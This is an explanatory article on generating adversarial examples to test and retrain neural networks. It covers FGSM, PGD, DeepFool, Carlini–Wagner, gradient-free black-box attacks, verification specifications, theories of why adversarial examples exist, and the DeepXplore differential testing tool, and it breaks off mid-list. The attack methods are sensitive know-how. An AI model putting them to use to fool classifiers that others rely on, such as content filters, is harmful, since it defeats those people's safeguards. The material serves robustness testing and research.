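# Generating adversarial counterexamples to test and retrain neural networks

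## What counts as a counterexample to a neural network?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A counterexample to a network is an input on which the network violates a stated requirement, such as giving the correct label. If a digit reader labels a handwritten 7 as a 1, that image is a counterexample. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, which is made by taking an input that the network handles correctly and deliberately changing it very slightly until the output is wrong. An attack is any procedure that searches for adversarial examples, including those that developers run on their own networks to test them.

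### Scores, loss and two gradients

The standard setting is image classification. A greyscale image enters the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) writes the network as a function f that takes this list and returns a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Layers of simple units called neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero (a "ReLU").

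Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is a measure of error. A common loss turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

A gradient lists the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each number in some set changes. During training, those numbers are the weights. The algorithm keeps the image fixed and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A search for counterexamples instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used the same reversal in a testing tool, but followed the gradients of the neurons' outputs instead of the loss. Finding the input gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the routine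 that computes the training gradient, also computes the input gradient.

Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights, which testers call white-box access. With black-box access, they can submit inputs and observe outputs but can't compute the gradient, so they must estimate it, use a different network's gradient, or search without one.

### How small is a small change?

If a four-pixel image, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), is changed to (0.23, 0.46, 0.70, 0.90), the first pixel goes up by 0.03, the second goes down by 0.04, and the other two stay the same. A norm combines these differences into a single size. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.04. Shifting all four pixels by 0.04 instead would give the same L∞ size but an L2 size of 0.08.

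The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a search may make, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. A budget of 0.05 allows only the first copy under L2 but both copies under L∞.

One way to choose ε is to base it on the precision of the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a difference smaller than that. But the same paper uses an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, far above this limit, on the grounds that each pixel in those images amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without trouble. So ε reflects somebody's judgement about which changes leave the right answer the same, and that judgement can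 be mistaken.

Small changes to individual pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose the input gradient at the four-pixel image is (3, −2, 1, −4). Moving every pixel by 0.04 in the direction of its slope raises the loss by about 0.04 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 0.4. If the directions are random instead, the increases and decreases cancel on average. For a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to n while their L∞ size stays at ε. The typical effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. On a 784-pixel digit with weights of equal magnitude, coordinated changes are therefore 28 times as effective as random ones of the same L∞ size. Many real networks behave enough like weighted sums locally for the argument to apply to them too.

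### The discovery

By 2004 spammers were getting past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject prominent for neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gave x + r the label l and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method.

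"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small changes caused a misclassification for every image tested, in every network studied. The paper shows a set of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled "ostrich" after changes that a viewer can hardly see. The average root-mean-square distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 per pixel.

Their experiments with handwritten digits distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary test errors, which are easily confused with them. An ordinary test error is an unmodified image that the network gets wrong. One small network had an error of 1.64% on the test set and none on its training set, but distortions averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The low test error was accurate, but it didn't reveal that the network would misclassify images very close to ones it got right.

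Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range, until the digits were hardly readable. Accuracy was still 51%, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. They suggested as a possible explanation that the failures occur in pockets of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which lie close to virtually every image. They said they did not know how often such pockets occur.

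The failures also transferred between networks. The researchers split the training digits into two halves and trained three networks, two on one half and one on the other. Two of the three had the same design but shared no training images. Images made to fool one of this pair caused an error rate of 5.9% in the other, compared with 2.4% for noise of equal size. When the researchers magnified the distortion to 0.1, the error rates were 43% for the adversarial images and 2.7% for noise. This transfer is why a black-box attacker can have some success using another network's gradient.

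The definition has barely changed in thirteen years. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, intended to cause a wrong output.

### Deciding that an output is wrong

All of this assumes that somebody can tell when an output is wrong. That is easy for an image from a test set, because a person has labelled it, but an input newly generated by a program has no label. Software testers call whatever distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect an oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces this use of "oracle" to William Howden in 1978.

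For learned systems the problem is close to circular. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a failing test as an input x whose predicted label differs from O(x), where O assigns every input its correct output. But with access to O, nobody would need to train a network to approximate it. Testers get by with partial substitutes, and five of them recur:

1. Somebody has already labelled the input. The test set lists an image as a 7, and the network outputs 1.
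2. Two networks for the same task disagree. One steering network turns left where the other turns right.
3. The answer changes after a change that should not matter. The steering angle jumps when a tester adds fog to the same stretch of road.
4. The output breaks a formal specification. A collision-avoidance network reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close by and on a collision course.
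5. A judge rejects the output. A person, or a second language model, reads a chatbot's reply and marks it as harmful.

An adversarial image usually takes the known label of the original image, on the assumption that the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. The copied label is trustworthy only if the perturbation budget, the maximum change allowed, is small enough for that assumption to hold.

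The use of disagreement as an oracle comes from differential testing, which finds errors by comparing outputs that should agree, without knowing the right answer. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes giving the same machine-generated programs to several C compilers and looking for differences in the results. He warns that two different results may both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. The opposite failure is harder to notice. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that separate implementations can share the same error, in which case their outputs agree. Networks trained on overlapping data are obvious candidates for this problem.

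The unchanged-answer rule is an example of what testers call a metamorphic relation, a known link between a change in the input and the change, if any, in the output. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know sin(1.234) can still check that the program returns the same value for π − 1.234. The program has a bug if the two values differ, though both may be wrong even when they match.

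Judges cover the cases where no rule exists, but both human and model judges have limits. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, so labelling malware by hand does not scale. Using a model as the judge takes less human work, but the model can make errors of its own.

Fuzzing, the other import from software testing, began with a crude oracle that checked only whether a program crashed or hung, not whether its output was right. The idea came from a storm, when line noise on a dial-up connection inserted stray characters into one researcher's commands and crashed programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to standard utilities and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of them on most of the systems they tested. Later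 fuzzers repeatedly mutate existing inputs, called seeds, and keep the variants that produce new behavior. For networks, "new" often means activating neurons that earlier inputs left inactive, which increases a measure called neuron coverage. The crash oracle is of little use for networks, because a network fed random pixels normally returns a label instead of crashing. A fuzzer for networks therefore needs one of the five oracles above.

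### Specifications

A formal specification gives the clearest definition of a counterexample. It consists of a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have on all of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote such specifications for 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Their program either proves that a property holds or returns an input that violates it, and it proved several properties of these networks. Huang and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for methods that provide such a guarantee. Testing and attacks only search for violations, which takes less computation and works on much larger networks.

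Robustness to small changes can be specified in the same way. For an image x and a budget ε, the allowed inputs are all images within ε of x, and the property is that the network gives each of them the same label it gives x. Every adversarial example within the budget is then a counterexample to that specification. But a counterexample may not be an adversarial example, because if the network mislabels x, the specification requires it to repeat the mistake on every allowed input.

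Anyone can check a counterexample of this kind by running the network on it once. The annual competition for verification tools bases its rules on this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers usually do not know in advance whether a property holds. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must prove it by supplying a valid input. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports and run the input through a reference program themselves. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

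Some cases are still borderline because computers round their arithmetic, so an input very near the boundary can violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Since 2026, the input must lie inside the allowed set with no tolerance. If the output violates the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

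### Tests and training data

People use counterexamples to test neural networks and to retrain them. In testing, one valid counterexample is enough to show that a network fails a requirement, but it doesn't show how often users will run into the failure. A set of counterexamples used for retraining should improve the network on inputs outside the set, which is much harder to achieve.

Testing and training also require different things from an oracle. When two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and that may be all a tester needs to know. Training also requires the correct answer, which the disagreement does not provide.

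Then there is the question of what "better" means. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a network classifies correctly; robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Extra training data can raise one and leave the other where it was. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise at the full budget on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples. Without the noise the figure had been 89.4%. (Adversarial training, which generates fresh adversarial examples at every training step, is a different procedure.)

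Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adversarial examples that work as tests may not be enough for retraining. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit network and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard penalty on large weights. Perturbed images had reduced accuracy to zero in tests, but training on them produced this improvement only when the researchers also perturbed the values inside the network, layer by layer, and trained the layers above on the result.

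## How are adversarial examples computed?

Most attacks on image classifiers look for either the change that raises the loss most within a fixed perturbation budget ε or the smallest change that flips the label. Both problems have exact solutions when a score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Real networks are more complicated, so the main white-box methods treat the network as a weighted sum for small changes to the image.

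### A single step

A model computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. A change η moves the score by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each pixel by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). This raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of w.

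For a 784-pixel image of a digit, if every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the aligned change moves the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. A change with random signs typically moves it by 1/28 as much, or 0.14. If the correct class leads by 2, the aligned change flips the label, while a random one almost never does.

The loss of a network is not a weighted sum, but very close to an image x it behaves like one: L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η, where g is the input gradient. Putting g in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

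x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. This version is untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss on that label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

For logistic regression, which classifies using a single weighted sum, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 (on rescaled pixels), giving its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

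### Many small steps

FGSM uses the gradient at x for the whole distance ε, which can fail badly when the loss is curved. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 10δ². The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to δ = 0.1, where the gain is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If we instead take steps of 0.01 and recompute the gradient before each one, we stop after five steps at δ = 0.05, where the gain reaches its maximum of 0.025.

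Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in this way. Despite the name, attackers use it to climb the loss:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: pull any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then restart from another random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

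Under the L∞ norm, the projection clips the change to each pixel to between −ε and ε. Under L2, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer than that. The random start helps because the gradient at x can be misleading, and the restarts help because different starts lead to different local maxima of the loss.

PGD finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses, but it takes more computation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both methods on networks that they had trained to resist attack. Their digit classifier had an accuracy of 98.8% on unmodified images. At ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced this to 95.6%, forty PGD steps from one start to 93.2%, and a hundred steps from each of twenty starts to 89.3%. The last attack needs up to 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM needs one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on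 the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty PGD steps, so testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points. When ε is small, the two methods often find similar images because the loss is nearly linear over such a small range.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss peaks it found were far apart, in almost perpendicular directions from one another, but nearly equal in height. The team therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

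### The smallest change that flips the label

Without a fixed budget, the problem is to minimise the size of the change r, subject to x + r getting a different label. For a linear classifier with two classes this is school geometry. The classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way there under L2 runs at right angles to it:

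r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

The length of r is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. With the 784 weights of size 0.05, ‖w‖ is 1.4. An image with a score of 1.4 is at distance 1 from the boundary, so r changes every pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack on networks. It replaces each class's score with a linear approximation at the current image and calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class. It moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries, computes new gradients there because the real boundary is curved, and repeats until the label changes. It enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across the real boundary. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

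DeepFool does come close to finding the smallest change that fools the network. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), its changes averaged 0.19% of the L2 size of the image. FGSM needed 4.7%, with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Part of that 25-fold gap comes from measuring in L2, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε and so makes large L2 changes by design. A fairer comparison is with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimises L2. On one digit classifier, the relative size of the changes was 0.20 for DeepFool and 0.25 for the older method. DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image on a laptop, and the older method took over four seconds.

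DeepFool goes to whichever wrong label is nearest. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. They put both aims into one quantity and minimised it by gradient descent:

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the raw score (the "logit") of class i, before the network converts scores into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If an image of a 7 scores 5 for "7" and 2 for the target "1", then f is 3. It reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest other score, and after that, only shrinking δ lowers the total. A larger κ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin, which makes the image more likely to fool other networks.

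The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search does best by leaving the image alone, and the attack fails. A c that is too large produces a bigger change than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works. They also write each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 whatever value v takes.

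Carlini and Wagner's choice of raw scores instead of the usual loss matters, because among the seven versions of f they compared, the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. Probabilities work poorly because they are almost flat around a confidently classified image. For one version of f that used them, the average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. With raw scores, Carlini and Wagner could in one extreme case mislead an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also broke defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop attacks.

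Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 norm directly, because the norm counts the altered pixels and a count is not differentiable. Carlini and Wagner instead run the L2 attack, freeze the pixels that matter least, and repeat with the rest until the attack fails. Newer work does use gradients to minimise L0, such as the σ-zero attack (2025), which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cites.

While a fixed-budget attack checks each image for a failure at a single value of ε, a minimum-norm attack finds a distance from each image to a failure, and a tester can use these distances to calculate the accuracy at any ε. Each distance is an upper bound, because a better search might find a closer failure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks into an ensemble.

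### Searching without the gradient

An attacker with only black-box access has to work without the target's gradient. One option is to train a substitute network for the same task, attack it with a white-box method, and submit the resulting examples to the target. This requires either training data similar to the target's or enough queries to have the target label a new training set. Once the substitute is trained, the attack needs almost no queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report that examples made on several substitutes at once had fooled a target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

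Transfer is unreliable, however, especially for targeted attacks, and depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. Mądry and colleagues' resistant CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% accuracy on clean images to 50.0% under seven PGD steps on its own gradient. When the attack instead used the gradient of a copy trained separately in the same way, the original network's accuracy fell to 64.2%. With a copy that had ordinary training, it fell only to 86.0%.

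If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate its gradient. Nudging one pixel at a time is hopeless for large images: a 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, each needing at least one query, for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the pixels at once in random directions u₁, …, uₙ and query both sides of the image:

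g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

P is the probability of the target label, and σ is the size of the nudge. The estimate weights each direction by how much it raises P. It is noisy, but PGD uses only its signs and tolerates a lot of noise. When the model returns only the probability of its top label, the attack starts from an image that already has the target label and blends in the original step by step, keeping the target label on top. When the model returns no probabilities, the attack submits many noisy copies of an image and uses the share that receive the target label in place of P.

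*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It changes square blocks of pixels at random positions and keeps a change if it makes the scores less favorable to the correct label. On ImageNet, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L∞ attack of its kind.

A third family of attacks searches from the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes, and needs only that label. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original constant, with a small move towards the original. If the label becomes correct, the attack discards the step. The final changes are about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but the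 attack is slow because discarded steps also use queries.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses random moves that fail to cause a misclassification, as well as those that succeed, to choose its direction. It first finds the decision boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one. At the boundary, it tries a batch of small random moves, weights each by +1 if the resulting label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and averages them. Moves towards the misclassified side reinforce one another, so the average approximates the direction of the gradient. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance from the original image after 1,000 queries was 0.56, against 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries the distances were 0.13 and 0.27, so the advantage was much larger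 with fewer queries.

| Search | Access | Typical cost for one image | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Gradients | 7 forward and 37 backward passes | Brendel and colleagues |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes | Brendel and colleagues |
| Gradient estimates | All probabilities | 11,550 queries | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Gradient estimates | Top label and its probability | 49,624 queries | Ilyas and colleagues |
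| Gradient estimates | Top label | 2.7 million queries | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | 1.2 million queries | Brendel and colleagues |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Top label | About 1,000 queries (untargeted) or 10,000–20,000 (targeted) | Chen and colleagues |

These query counts, all for ImageNet networks, are not strictly comparable. Ilyas and colleagues had to produce a particular wrong label within ε = 0.05, while Brendel and colleagues ran an untargeted search until it stopped improving, long after the change had become nearly invisible. Still, withholding the probabilities clearly increases the number of queries an attack needs. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, so 2.7 million queries for one image would have cost about $6,500.

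Recent work has concentrated on the label-only case. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) attributes the Boundary Attack's high query count to its failure to use what earlier queries revealed, much as Chen and colleagues had. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, show that one family of label-only attacks, which flip the signs of blocks of pixel changes, in effect approximates the sign of the true gradient, which FGSM computes in one pass. Their own attack chooses a starting pattern without queries and beat earlier label-only attacks on commercial services and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

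### Changes that no norm describes

Norms compare images pixel by pixel, which people don't do, so a norm can be large for a change that people barely see. Shifting a black-and-white digit one pixel to the right changes some pixels along the edges of the strokes from 0 to 1. The L∞ size of the change is therefore 1, the largest possible, although hardly anybody would notice it. Brightening an image by 0.2 throughout is just as harmless, but it also far exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size.

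Rotations and shifts are easy to search because they have only three parameters, an angle and two offsets. A tester can try every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts in 775 queries, without using gradients. Lighting adds a few more parameters, and a simulator adds many more. For an adversarial patch, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone. To make a patch that works as a printed sticker, the attacker maximises the average loss over many backgrounds, positions and angles.

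Attackers can also use a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. They search over the list instead of the pixels. *AdvFlow* (2020) combines query-based search with a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into images through reversible steps. Text has no pixels to adjust, so it needs other methods.

Without a norm, testers have no single number ε for comparing results. A rotation limit of 30 degrees and a pixel-change limit of 8/255, for example, have no common scale. It is also less safe to assume that a changed input keeps its original label, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and a generator may draw a different object. There may also be no simple set of allowed inputs to project onto or to write into a specification.

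Limiting the norm of a perturbation doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct either. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget (ε) above 0.5 per pixel lets an attacker turn every image uniformly grey. An earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 must therefore have used a weak attack.

### Why do such examples exist?

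*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that adversarial examples fill dense regions, which counts against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier view that they lie in rare, scattered pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. They argued that a network that behaves like a weighted sum shares the weakness illustrated by the 3.92 in the example above. The success of FGSM supports this explanation, as does the failure of purely linear classifiers on adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly between an original image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

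*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly and found evidence against it. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the paper computed exactly where one piece ends and the next begins along a line of inputs. The original and the adversarial image were on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That seems too strong, since a line of many short segments with similar slopes is still nearly straight. The larger problem is that the linear account explains how small changes add up but not why training produces weights that make them add up to a wrong answer.

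Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks learn features that are useful but not robust. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image. If the average is 0.1 and the attacker can shift f by 0.3, the feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average is −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns non-robust features along with the shapes that people use.

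Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Change the image very slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat". To a person it is still a dog.
3. Store it with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

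Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the network still classified 63.3% of the real test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so that all dogs became "cats". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. The small changes must have carried real information about the new classes, and the network often relied on it instead of the misleading shapes.

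This also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by transferred adversarial examples.

The researchers who replied accept the experiment but draw narrower conclusions from it. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version a little information about the new label also leaks into the robust features, which accounts for a small part of the 63.3%. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed version, because its robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no non-robust features. They don't transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues agree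 that vulnerability can also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The distinction matters for retraining because removing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, whereas making a network stop using a predictive feature may.

The newest account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), starts from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles, so activating one also slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their effects on one target feature add up, just as small changes to many pixels do in the linear argument.

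Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units, and varied how much superposition occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to attacks, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to infer superposition from how well a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found the predicted geometry in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

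*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this fall in superposition to non-robust features. On synthetic data, where the experimenters chose which features were robust, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones. It then had fewer features to store and needed less superposition. If large networks behave the same way, superposition in ResNet18 may have fallen only because the network dropped those features. The fall would then be weak evidence that superposition had made the network vulnerable. The small networks provide better evidence of this, because Gorton and Lewis varied superposition in them directly.

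## How do differential tools drive outputs apart with small changes?

Unlike the attacks described so far, differential testing doesn't require the tester to know an image's correct label. A tool changes an unlabelled input until two outputs that should agree differ. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, compares the outputs of several networks built for the same task. DLFuzz followed a year later and compares one network's outputs before and after a small change. Both tools use input gradients to choose their changes, much as PGD does. They also try to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, on the theory that untested parts of a network may contain undetected errors.

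### Neuron coverage

The theory comes from ordinary software testing. Testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs. This measure is almost useless for neural networks, since every input passes through the same lines of code. Pei and colleagues gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, and the inputs ran 100% of the lines in every case.

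They proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write it in this form:

NC(T, t) = |{n : f(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and f(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Suppose a network has five neurons. One image activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 2 and 4. Together they activate neurons 1, 2 and 4, so the coverage is 3/5, or 60%.

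The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper differs by one symbol. It counts a neuron only if every input in T activates it, so in this example only neuron 2 counts and coverage is 20%. Under that formula, adding a test could never raise coverage, so it is almost certainly a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold and on how the tester scales the neurons' outputs. When layers have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues subtract the lowest output in a layer from each output and divide by the layer's range. Outputs of 2, 3 and 6 become 0, 0.25 and 1, so at a threshold of t = 0.75 only the third neuron counts as active. Doubling all three outputs would not change this, because each neuron is compared with the rest of its layer on the same input. At this threshold, ten random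 inputs covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, but at most 1.5% in three ImageNet classifiers.

To show that neuron coverage reflects differences between inputs, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of images on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, while images of two different digits shared 46. More varied tests therefore cover more neurons, but the comparison did not test whether the extra coverage exposes more faults.

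### DeepXplore sets one network against the others

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task. Suppose that three classifiers all label a photograph "car", and call this shared label c. The program picks one of them at random, network j, and changes the photograph so as to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term keeps the probability of "car" high in the other networks, and the second lowers it in network j. In the third term, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no saved test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

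Suppose the three networks give "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.88, the program has picked the third, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms come to 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.88 = 0.87. After some changes to the input, the probabilities are 0.86, 0.80 and 0.30, and the total rises to 1.36 because the third network's probability has fallen far more than the other two. If λ₂ is 0.1 and the inactive neuron's output has gone from 0 to 2, the third term adds 0.2.

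The search runs as follows:

1. Take the next seed and note the label on which all the networks agree.
2. Pick one network at random to be the odd one out.
3. Pick an inactive neuron at random and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
4. Alter the gradient so that the next step keeps the input realistic.
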